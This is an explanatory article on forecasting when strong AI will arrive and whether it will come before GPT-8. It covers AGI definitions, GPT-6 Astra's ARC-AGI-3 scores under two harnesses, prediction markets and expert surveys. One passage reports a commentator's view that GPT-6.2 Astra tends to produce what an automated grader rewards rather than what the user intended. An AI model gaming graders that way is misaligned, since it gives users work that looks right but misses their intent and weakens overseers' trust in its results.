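# When strong AI will arrive, and whether it will come before GPT-8

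## What does it mean to say that strong AI will arrive before GPT-8?

Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters usually put a calendar date on its arrival, but they can also estimate whether it will come before another event, such as the release of OpenAI's future model GPT-8. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, greeted it as the start of a new era. The claim that strong AI will arrive before GPT-8 could therefore come true through a later GPT-6 model, GPT-7, or a system from one of OpenAI's rivals.

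Some definitions of strong AI require more than the ability to do work. IBM's *What is strong AI?* treats "strong AI" and "AGI" as synonyms, which is common usage, but includes self-awareness in the definition. The forecasts concern what a system can do, so we can use them without settling whether it would be conscious.

### How a GPT model works

A GPT model is a neural network, in this case a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer" (The Information), and a transformer is the type of neural network used.

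Pretraining is the first and oldest stage of building a GPT model. Given the words "The capital of France is", an untrained network spreads its probability more or less at random over the whole vocabulary. The training program compares this output with the word that actually follows, "Paris", and shifts every adjustable number in the network slightly in the direction that would have made "Paris" more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the interviewer Cleo Abram in August 2025 that many experts had mocked the idea behind GPT-1, that a network could pick up physics or programming by guessing words. He also said that GPT-1 was no good, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025). OpenAI carried on because of scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably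 as its developers add computing power and data, though the increases had to span many orders of magnitude.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also treats computing power as the most important factor. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", produced by repeating one simple optimisation step a vast number of times, and he regards most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. This is why so many forecasts of strong AI start from the amount of computing power that companies can buy.

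A model that has only been pretrained continues text, but does not reliably follow instructions or work through hard problems. Later stages of training improve both abilities. OpenAI (2023), in slides on the US Department of Energy's website, called these stages post-training and included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the training program adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Software can also replace the human judges in reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, software checks the results, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. Pachocki says OpenAI first got convincing results with this method in mid-2023, in a project named RLSlow, when pretrained models began to form their own chains of thought, which are long written workings that precede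 an answer. Altman credits the method with the reasoning models o1 and o3 and with the progress in GPT-5. The forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* lists it among the main drivers of recent progress, along with larger pretraining runs and letting models think for longer about each question.

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. A person sets a goal, and the model writes a command, such as a web search or a click on a button. Software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This repeats until the job is done or the model stops without finishing. OpenAI's launch notice, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, advertised the new model as an agent: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Agents matter to forecasts of strong AI because most intellectual work consists of long jobs with many steps, and a system that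 only answers questions could not do them.

A GPT generation is a whole-number step in the series, such as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6. OpenAI also releases many models between the whole numbers. Manifold's *Which model numbers will OpenAI release* lists 4o, 4.1 and 4.5 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 5.1 and 5.2 within months of GPT-5. None of these begins a new generation, and a future GPT-7.5 would not count as GPT-8.

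### Probabilities and median dates

Nobody knows when strong AI will arrive, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The Information reported that traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, at one point had a median date of 2036 for AGI. They thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after it, which doesn't mean they expected it in that year in particular.

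Predictions can vary very widely around their median. *Forecasting AGI*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4o, describes a question on Metaculus, a site that pools the predictions of many forecasters. The median was around the middle of 2030, and the middle half of the predictions ran from December 2026 to March 2039. The post also shows how much a forecast depends on its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. The question counted AGI as reached once a system averaged 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject, and scored 90% on the first attempt at a set of programming problems. GPT-4o already had 88.7% on MMLU. A system could meet those conditions and still be unable to do much of the work in an ordinary office.

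"Strong AI before GPT-8" compares two uncertain dates. Let T be the date on which strong AI arrives and G the date on which OpenAI releases GPT-8. The claim is that T is earlier than G. To find its probability, a forecaster takes each possible date for GPT-8, estimates the chance that strong AI comes before it, and averages the results, giving more weight to the likelier dates:

P(T < G) = Σ P(G = g) × P(T < g | G = g), summed over every possible date g.

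Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-8 is equally likely to come out in two, three or four years. Suppose also that strong AI has a 20% chance of arriving within two years, 30% within three and 40% within four, regardless of when GPT-8 comes out. The probability that strong AI arrives before GPT-8 is then 30%, the average of the three chances. Comparing median dates would miss this possibility, because the median date for strong AI is later than the last possible date for GPT-8.

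The two dates depend on some of the same factors. Cheaper chips would bring both forward, and a legal limit on training would push both back. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure how fast AI will progress in general and still have a fairly firm view on which event will come first. The order depends on things that shift one date but not the other, such as a breakthrough at a rival company or a decision by OpenAI to number its models differently.

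### Where the claim comes from

The claim has no known author, but several similar claims appear in forum posts and prediction markets, and they help show what kind of claim it is.

In spring 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was one of several markets on whether AGI would come before some other event. Traders gave AGI a 33% chance of arriving before a human walked on the Moon again, 69% before a human walked on Mars, and 56% before fusion reactors. The gap between the Moon and Mars figures comes entirely from the traders' views on space travel. A probability for "AGI before GPT-8" would likewise depend partly on expectations about OpenAI's release schedule, so it wouldn't measure only optimism about AI.

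Other markets have also used GPT numbers to mark when AI will reach a milestone. Manifold's *Which, if any, GPT-n will outperform AlphaGeometry merely via prompting, by 2030?* let traders bet on which generation from GPT-4 to GPT-9 would be the first to beat a specialised Google system at olympiad geometry. GPT-6 was the favourite at 21%, with GPT-8 at 12%. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* tied strong AI to a single generation and depended on whether OpenAI made that claim at the launch. It resolved to "No" in August 2025.

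Among OpenAI's leaders, its president, Greg Brockman, came closest to claiming that strong AI will arrive before GPT-8, when Thompson (2026) asked him about the new model in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to a summary in Chinese by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might cross most people's threshold for AGI. If he is right, strong AI, at least by most people's standard, arrives well before GPT-8. But Brockman did not mention GPT-8, and no one seems to have made the claim explicitly, so it is best treated as a proposition to test.

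GPT-8 became a marker largely through Altman. In the August 2025 interview, given as GPT-5 came out, Abram asked him what AI might do for health by 2035. "I want GPT-8 to go cure a particular cancer," Altman answered. In his scenario, GPT-8 would read everything on the subject and request that a technician run nine experiments. Two months later, when the cells had grown, it would analyse the results and request one more experiment. It would then have the laboratory synthesise a molecule and test it on mice, then on people, and finally explain how to take the drug through the American regulator. Altman also said that GPT-6 discovering new science felt within reach, so he seems to have used the higher number for a more distant ambition. He was expressing a hope, and he gave no date for GPT-8.

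A month later he used the name again, in conversation with the British physicist David Deutsch. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced of an AI's general intelligence if, in a few years, GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity and could tell ...", meaning how it had solved the problem and why it had chosen to work on it. Quantum gravity is the theory that would join Einstein's account of gravity to quantum mechanics. Deutsch agreed that he would. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that nobody can test for general intelligence the way one tests software, because human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing what to care about. On that view, GPT-8's reasons for choosing the problem would matter at least as much as its solution.

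Windows Central reported the exchange as a stronger claim under the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, which continues "if it solves quantum gravity". Altman had proposed this condition and asked for an opinion on it, without predicting that GPT-8 would meet it. The article also objects that a model might solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. If strong AI means the ability to do nearly all intellectual work, the objection is sound, because developing a theory of physics is only one piece of that work. Altman's example also doesn't support the claim that strong AI will come before GPT-8, since that claim would be false if GPT-8 were the first system to qualify.

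By autumn 2026, "GPT-8" also referred to work in progress. 新智元's *GPT-6还没玩明白，OpenAI高管：八九成研究已押向GPT-7、GPT-8* (2026) reported on 6 October that Boris Power, who leads applied research at OpenAI, had said that about 80 to 90% of the company's research was aimed at GPT-7, GPT-8 and later generations. Power reportedly added that people inside OpenAI considered some of the work on improving current models extremely short-sighted, because the next generation may remove the weakness being fixed. If the report is accurate, OpenAI expects the series to continue under the same name. This does not show that GPT-8 is close, because the figure combines at least three generations and research aimed at a model can begin years before anyone trains it.

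### Two readings of "GPT-8"

"GPT-8" most plainly means the first model that OpenAI releases under that name. Anyone will be able to check when that happens, but the name is a commercial decision. OpenAI could give the number to a modest improvement or save it for a large one. It could also abandon the series, which looked possible before GPT-5, when The Information suggested that the company might move its models to the "o" brand of its reasoning line.

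On the other reading, "GPT-8" means a level of scale. *GPT-8 may not be ASI*, a forum post from the GPT-4 period, defines GPT-8 by asking the reader to imagine the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 continuing up to GPT-8. By this definition, GPT-8 is any model four such jumps in computing power beyond GPT-4, regardless of its name or which company builds it.

A product named GPT-8 may not arrive at the same time as a GPT-8 level of scale, as the history of GPT-4.5 shows. OpenAI built that model, known internally as Orion, by the older method of increasing pretraining. "We did too big of a model," Altman told Abram; it was impressive but unwieldy. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning for reasoning was producing more improvement for the same computing power. So the very large model got a half-number, and the next whole number went to a model that owed much of its progress to reinforcement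 learning. If OpenAI assigns whole numbers faster than it completes the old jumps in scale, the product will appear before the level of scale, and strong AI will have less time to arrive before the product.

*GPT-8 may not be ASI* also argues that GPT-8 may fall short of artificial superintelligence (ASI), here meaning a system better than the best humans at every task. The post imagines each generation fixing its predecessor's weaknesses and showing new ones. Its GPT-7 can prove famous theorems but fails at olympiad geometry. Its GPT-8 is faster than any mathematician but may write a 200-page book with an error on page 154 that ruins the rest. These examples have not aged well, since by August 2025 Altman could already point to a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Steady progress can still leave stubborn gaps, but ASI is a higher bar than strong AI. A system can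 lose to the best humans at several tasks and still match skilled people at nearly all of them, so strong AI could arrive a generation before GPT-8 even if the post is right about GPT-8.

It is easier to decide whether the claim came true if "GPT-8" means the product, because its release is a public event with a date. The level of scale is more useful to people who forecast from computing power, since they can calculate with it.

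### Ties and awkward cases

The claim is true if any company builds strong AI while GPT-8 is still unreleased. That company could be Anthropic, Google or OpenAI itself, whose earlier model might be GPT-7 or an intermediate version between GPT-7 and GPT-8. The claim is false if GPT-8 is the first strong AI, because the two would then arrive together. It is also false if GPT-8 comes out and falls short, and strong AI follows, however much later.

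People can therefore reject the claim for opposite reasons. A researcher who expects strong AI to take decades will call the claim false, and so will an enthusiast who is sure that GPT-8 will be the first strong AI. A low probability for the claim does not by itself mean that strong AI is far away.

OpenAI will spend some time testing the finished GPT-8 before releasing it to the public. If that model is strong AI, one could argue that strong AI arrived before GPT-8 simply because it existed before the release. We should count an unreleased GPT-8 as GPT-8 to avoid this technicality.

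Strong AI may also arrive some time before anyone recognises it. Altman's cancer cure would need human trials, which take years, so GPT-8 could be on sale long before anyone could say that it had passed. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* handles this workably by fixing the order according to the date of the first system "eventually judged" to pass its threshold, even if the judgement comes later. Under that rule, the claim about GPT-8 would be true if experts concluded, a year after its launch, that some earlier model had already been strong AI.

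OpenAI might also never release a GPT-8. If strong AI arrives before the company abandons the name, the claim is true. Otherwise, the claim has no answer if "GPT-8" means a product, and we can judge it only by comparing strong AI's arrival with four jumps in computing power as large as those between earlier GPT models.

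## What would count as strong AI, and has it already arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes that strong AI is already here. If he is right, it arrived before GPT-8 and there is nothing left to forecast. But the foundation behind the test result that OpenAI advertised most heavily declined to call the tested model AGI. Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions, which differ a good deal in what they require a system to do.

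### The definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to steer it at every step, and "outperform" is stricter than "match". "Most" leaves room for jobs that the system can't do. That word is sometimes lost, as in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), which gave the definition as "all" economically valuable work, a far higher bar. OpenAI did not specify how to measure work, and counting occupations, hours or wages could give three different answers. It is also unclear whether physical work counts, such as bricklaying, which has economic value but which a language model cannot do. The usual meaning of strong AI leaves out physical work but requires nearly all intellectual work instead of most of it. The large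 surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard still, high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposes a scale that rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. To count as AGI at any level, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging" AGI does this about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are compared only with people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is measured against that of fluent writers of English. "Competent" is the level closest to what most people mean by strong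 AI.

Metaculus has two questions with much more concrete conditions. The weaker question requires a single system that can do four things:

- convince judges in a typed conversation that it is a person, which is a form of the Turing test;
- score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, made up of sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
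- explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams. The stronger question extends the Turing test to two hours, and the judges, who are trying to identify the machine, can send pictures and sound. It also requires the scores in academic knowledge and programming described earlier, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

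Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an "Einstein test". Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis wants to know whether a system can originate a theory, beyond solving problems that others have stated. Deutsch's quantum gravity example has a similar purpose. Almost every working physicist would fail the Einstein test, so it sets a standard of genius, well above what strong AI normally means.

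The oddest definition is financial. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, the most that OpenAI's early investors could receive. The definition mattered because Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once AGI arrived. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

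### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He was more tentative about Astra itself, saying he expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about now, and that "it might be about this model". He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he once predicted, as Forlini reported. Fried noted that Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" after leaving users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

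The company made no such claim in writing. The body of its launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world but uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* described this as "not quite declaring AGI". The article also noted that Altman had dismissed AGI as "not a super useful term" earlier in the year, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. Brockman knows the model far better than outsiders do, but he also had an obvious commercial reason to judge it generously, so his opinion is not strong evidence without test results to support it.

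Astra's most widely noticed result was its 99.9% score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tested Astra in two setups and published both results on launch day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's technology and 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup. The foundation praised Astra as meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

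### Why one model got two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public with no special experience of puzzles and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. ARC Prize judges a model on whether it finishes and on how efficiently it plays compared with this baseline. It measures efficiency because it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, just as efficiently, and the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed to learn the game.

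Among earlier models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

The setup matters because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. The software around the model, which developers call a harness, has to resend any information about earlier moves that the model needs. The standard harness returns the model's notes with the next screen, and any reasoning the model left out of its notes is lost. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses the record when it grows too long.

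This made more difference than the amount of reasoning that the testers allowed. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the best standard run. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the standard harness, the model probably spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had done a few moves before.

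OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the record had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with the technical setup around it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any one company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

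The standard harness is better for comparing models from rival companies. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapted one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still far higher than Sol's score and is the right figure to compare with it, as The Next Web noted when it corrected its own coverage. The adapted harness gives a better idea of what a customer can get out of the model, since any developer can use the same features. It is also closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

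ARC Prize reported that, in the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. This is consistent with the finding that people can solve every game, because different people can succeed at different games. By this measure, Astra is better than an ordinary person at learning unfamiliar games.

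The gap between the two setups remained in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the adapted one, the first perfect score by any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from October, had a wider gap than GPT-6.2 Astra, scoring 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% in the adapted one. Several companies' models now score so close to 100% with adapted setups that the benchmark can hardly separate them.

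### Which definitions do the models of late 2026 meet?

ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether a model meets OpenAI's charter definition, because playing these games is not economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests such work, but TechRepublic noted that the company published no GDPval score for Astra. The news site EconoTimes also concluded in October that the ARC-AGI-3 results do not settle whether Astra meets the charter definition.

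Astra's scores on the work-related tests on OpenAI's launch page vary widely. It scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, and 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web. On AutomationBench, which tests professional tasks, it scored only 41.4%, though that was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. OpenAI gave no human scores, so the 41.4% does not show that an office worker would do better, but scores this uneven are a poor basis for claiming that the model outperforms people at most work. The Next Web reported that in tests by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks but worse, by roughly the same amount, on a set of tasks weighted by their economic importance.

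GPT-6.2 Astra showed a different weakness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He says it also tends to produce what an automated grader would reward, even where the user intended something else, and that most feedback on the model has been negative. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but such a weakness would matter in almost every job. An employee who could prove theorems but regularly misunderstood instructions would need close supervision, and the charter requires high autonomy. The models of late 2026 probably fail the charter's test, though nobody has measured enough kinds of work to be sure. They are even further from strong AI in the usual sense.

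On Google DeepMind's scale, today's models are at least "emerging" AGI, since Morris and her colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at that level. It is hard to decide whether they are "competent", which means matching the median skilled adult on most tasks. They are far above that standard in mathematics, where Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. But the paper has no fixed list of tasks to test. People who give most weight to written questions with definite answers will probably say today's models are competent, while those who give most weight to long projects with unclear goals will probably disagree.

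Neither Metaculus question had resolved by 26 July 2026, when the median forecast for the weaker one was September 2027. The weaker question may be very close to resolving. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February that models had met every condition except the Atari game, according to the site Blockchain News. Astra's success at exploring unfamiliar games suggests that models may soon meet this condition too, although *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time, while the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move. The condition about training data could be harder to meet. Companies pretrain their models on vast amounts of web text, which almost certainly contains more than ten SAT exams, and they don't publish the data, so nobody outside can check. A model could easily have the required mathematical ability and still fail this condition.

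The robotics requirement is the main obstacle in the stronger question. Nothing on OpenAI's launch page shows Astra assembling a physical object, and the model's best new skill is operating software on a screen. A system could do all the work of an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer without resolving this question. If robotics turns out to be the slower part, Metaculus's date will be too late as a forecast for intellectual work alone.

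No leading model has a result on the Einstein test, which would be difficult to run. These models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a model trained only on text from that period would be much weaker for reasons unrelated to creativity. Recent mathematical achievements offer indirect evidence. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The proof meets a very high standard of problem-solving, but it doesn't pass the test Hassabis had in mind, because Bernhard Riemann had already stated the problem in 1859. Einstein had to see that gravity needed a new theory and decide what kind of theory it should be.

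It is also unclear whether any system has met the $100 billion threshold. OpenAI has been losing money, but the threshold reportedly applies to systems *capable* of generating that profit, which is hard to judge in advance. The definition also has little to do with intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product with a billion paying customers, and a system able to do any office job might make very little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

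ARC Prize's own definition also remains unmet. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, and the leading score there, 81.2%, falls short. But a system might deserve to count as AGI and still do badly in the standard harness, because it has to play while forgetting everything except a few written notes, and nobody expects a person to play well that way. The foundation has a better objection to relying on its benchmark, which is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

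### Does the bar keep rising?

Brockman's supporters can cite the ARC-AGI series as evidence that no result will ever be enough for the sceptics. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020, and GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The foundation then released a second version and a third. Models now score close to the maximum on both, and Faisal reports that a fourth, about inventing new ideas, should appear in early 2027.

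Experts have also been wrong about which abilities would stay out of AI's reach. ARC Prize admits that it expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after AI could finish the games. Astra ended that lead within six months of the benchmark's launch. François Chollet, who devised the series, had guessed that a leading model would take about a year to master the third version, according to a statement that a commenter reposted on Hacker News. If a test seemed to require general intelligence until a machine passed it, it is fair to ask whether people doubt the machine's abilities or just don't want to conclude that it is generally intelligent.

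The reply is that these tests were always stand-ins for something harder to measure. To its credit, ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's score came in, that mastering the benchmark would not prove AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the same view on the day Astra launched. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and thought it would perform best in fields where software can verify the answer. Mowshowitz's complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra fit that prediction fairly well.

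A test can stand in for an ability only as long as having that ability is the easiest way to pass. Once people build systems for the test, they find other ways. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That network is tiny by current standards and wouldn't be useful for other work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more capable system, built on a freely available language model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics card. His software let the model test guesses about each game's rules and save what it learned in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness. The conditions differed, so we can't use these scores to rank the two systems, and we certainly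 shouldn't conclude that the compressed model is closer to doing a lawyer's job.

The reply is convincing about benchmarks, but sceptics should still say what would be enough. The charter definition is vague, but it is useful here because OpenAI wrote it eight years before Astra and it doesn't need replacing each time a model passes an exam. Brockman's recent remarks lower the bar, since feeling that we are in the AGI era is a much weaker condition than outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Anyone who accepts his view should count the claim about GPT-8 as already true. Strong AI has not yet arrived under the charter definition, and a convincing case that it had would have to include results from a wide range of ordinary jobs, with skilled people doing the same work for comparison.

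## When do AI researchers expect strong AI?

The best-known forecast, 2047, comes from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for which AI Impacts, a small research project, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But AI Impacts also asked a question that sounds almost the same, and the combined answer was 2116. People still quote both dates, although the researchers gave them less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

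### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

AI researchers used to be far more doubtful. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that vote and a larger survey that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. The groups were people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field.

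Müller and Bostrom asked experts to name the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical human, and coined the term because they thought "AGI" would put some respondents off. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for a 50% chance was much later, 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none in the past, so very late answers pulled the mean up.

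Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that researchers who specialise in general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early, and that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts. The results partly support the objection. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance was 2040, while the other three groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The median for the 29 highly cited authors was 2050, which is probably a better guide to what leading researchers thought at the time than the overall figure of 2040.

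AI Impacts first ran its own survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. It kept the name HLMI but defined it as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which a machine could meet by doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The project emails researchers who have recently published at major AI conferences. It surveyed those from NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, getting 352 and 738 responses, and included six venues in 2023.

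The date researchers gave for a 50% chance barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report 2058 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for their own 2019 survey. When they resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but they say the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022 also gave 2060. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) warns against close comparison with the 2019 survey, which reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

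*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the survey taken little more than a year before. The later survey covered a wider set of venues, which may explain part of the change, but the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys is the more obvious cause.

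If the probability rises evenly from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it reaches 16% in 2030. That figure is for machines that beat people at everything, including physical work. Strong AI only has to match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, so the same researchers should consider it more likely by any given year.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. The title of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again.

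### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour". They were to count an occupation as fully automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and labour as fully automated once this held for every occupation. Their answers were very different:

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
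|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

It is hard to see how both 50% dates could be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Any future in which HLMI has arrived by a certain year is therefore also one in which full automation has become possible by that year:

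P(full automation by year y) ≥ P(HLMI by year y), for every y.

The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The two 10% dates are only ten years apart, so the groups disagreed much less about how soon this could happen than about how long it might take.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment can be slow, and people can go on doing a job for decades after it becomes automatable, but the questionnaire's instructions were to think about what would be feasible and ignore adoption. Some researchers may have had adoption in mind anyway, since that is how most of us picture a job disappearing, but the definition doesn't support RAND's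 explanation.

Another possibility is that the researchers who dated full automation allowed for wars or bans on AI research. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. A straight line between the two dates for occupations puts the chance of full automation by 2047 at about 15%, compared with 50% for HLMI. To explain the whole gap, disruption would have to prevent the technology in about 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then, and few researchers can have been that pessimistic.

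The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, researchers gave dates for several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. They therefore already had in mind a job that is hard to automate. "Every task" is more abstract, and a researcher who reads it may just think about how fast AI is improving in general.

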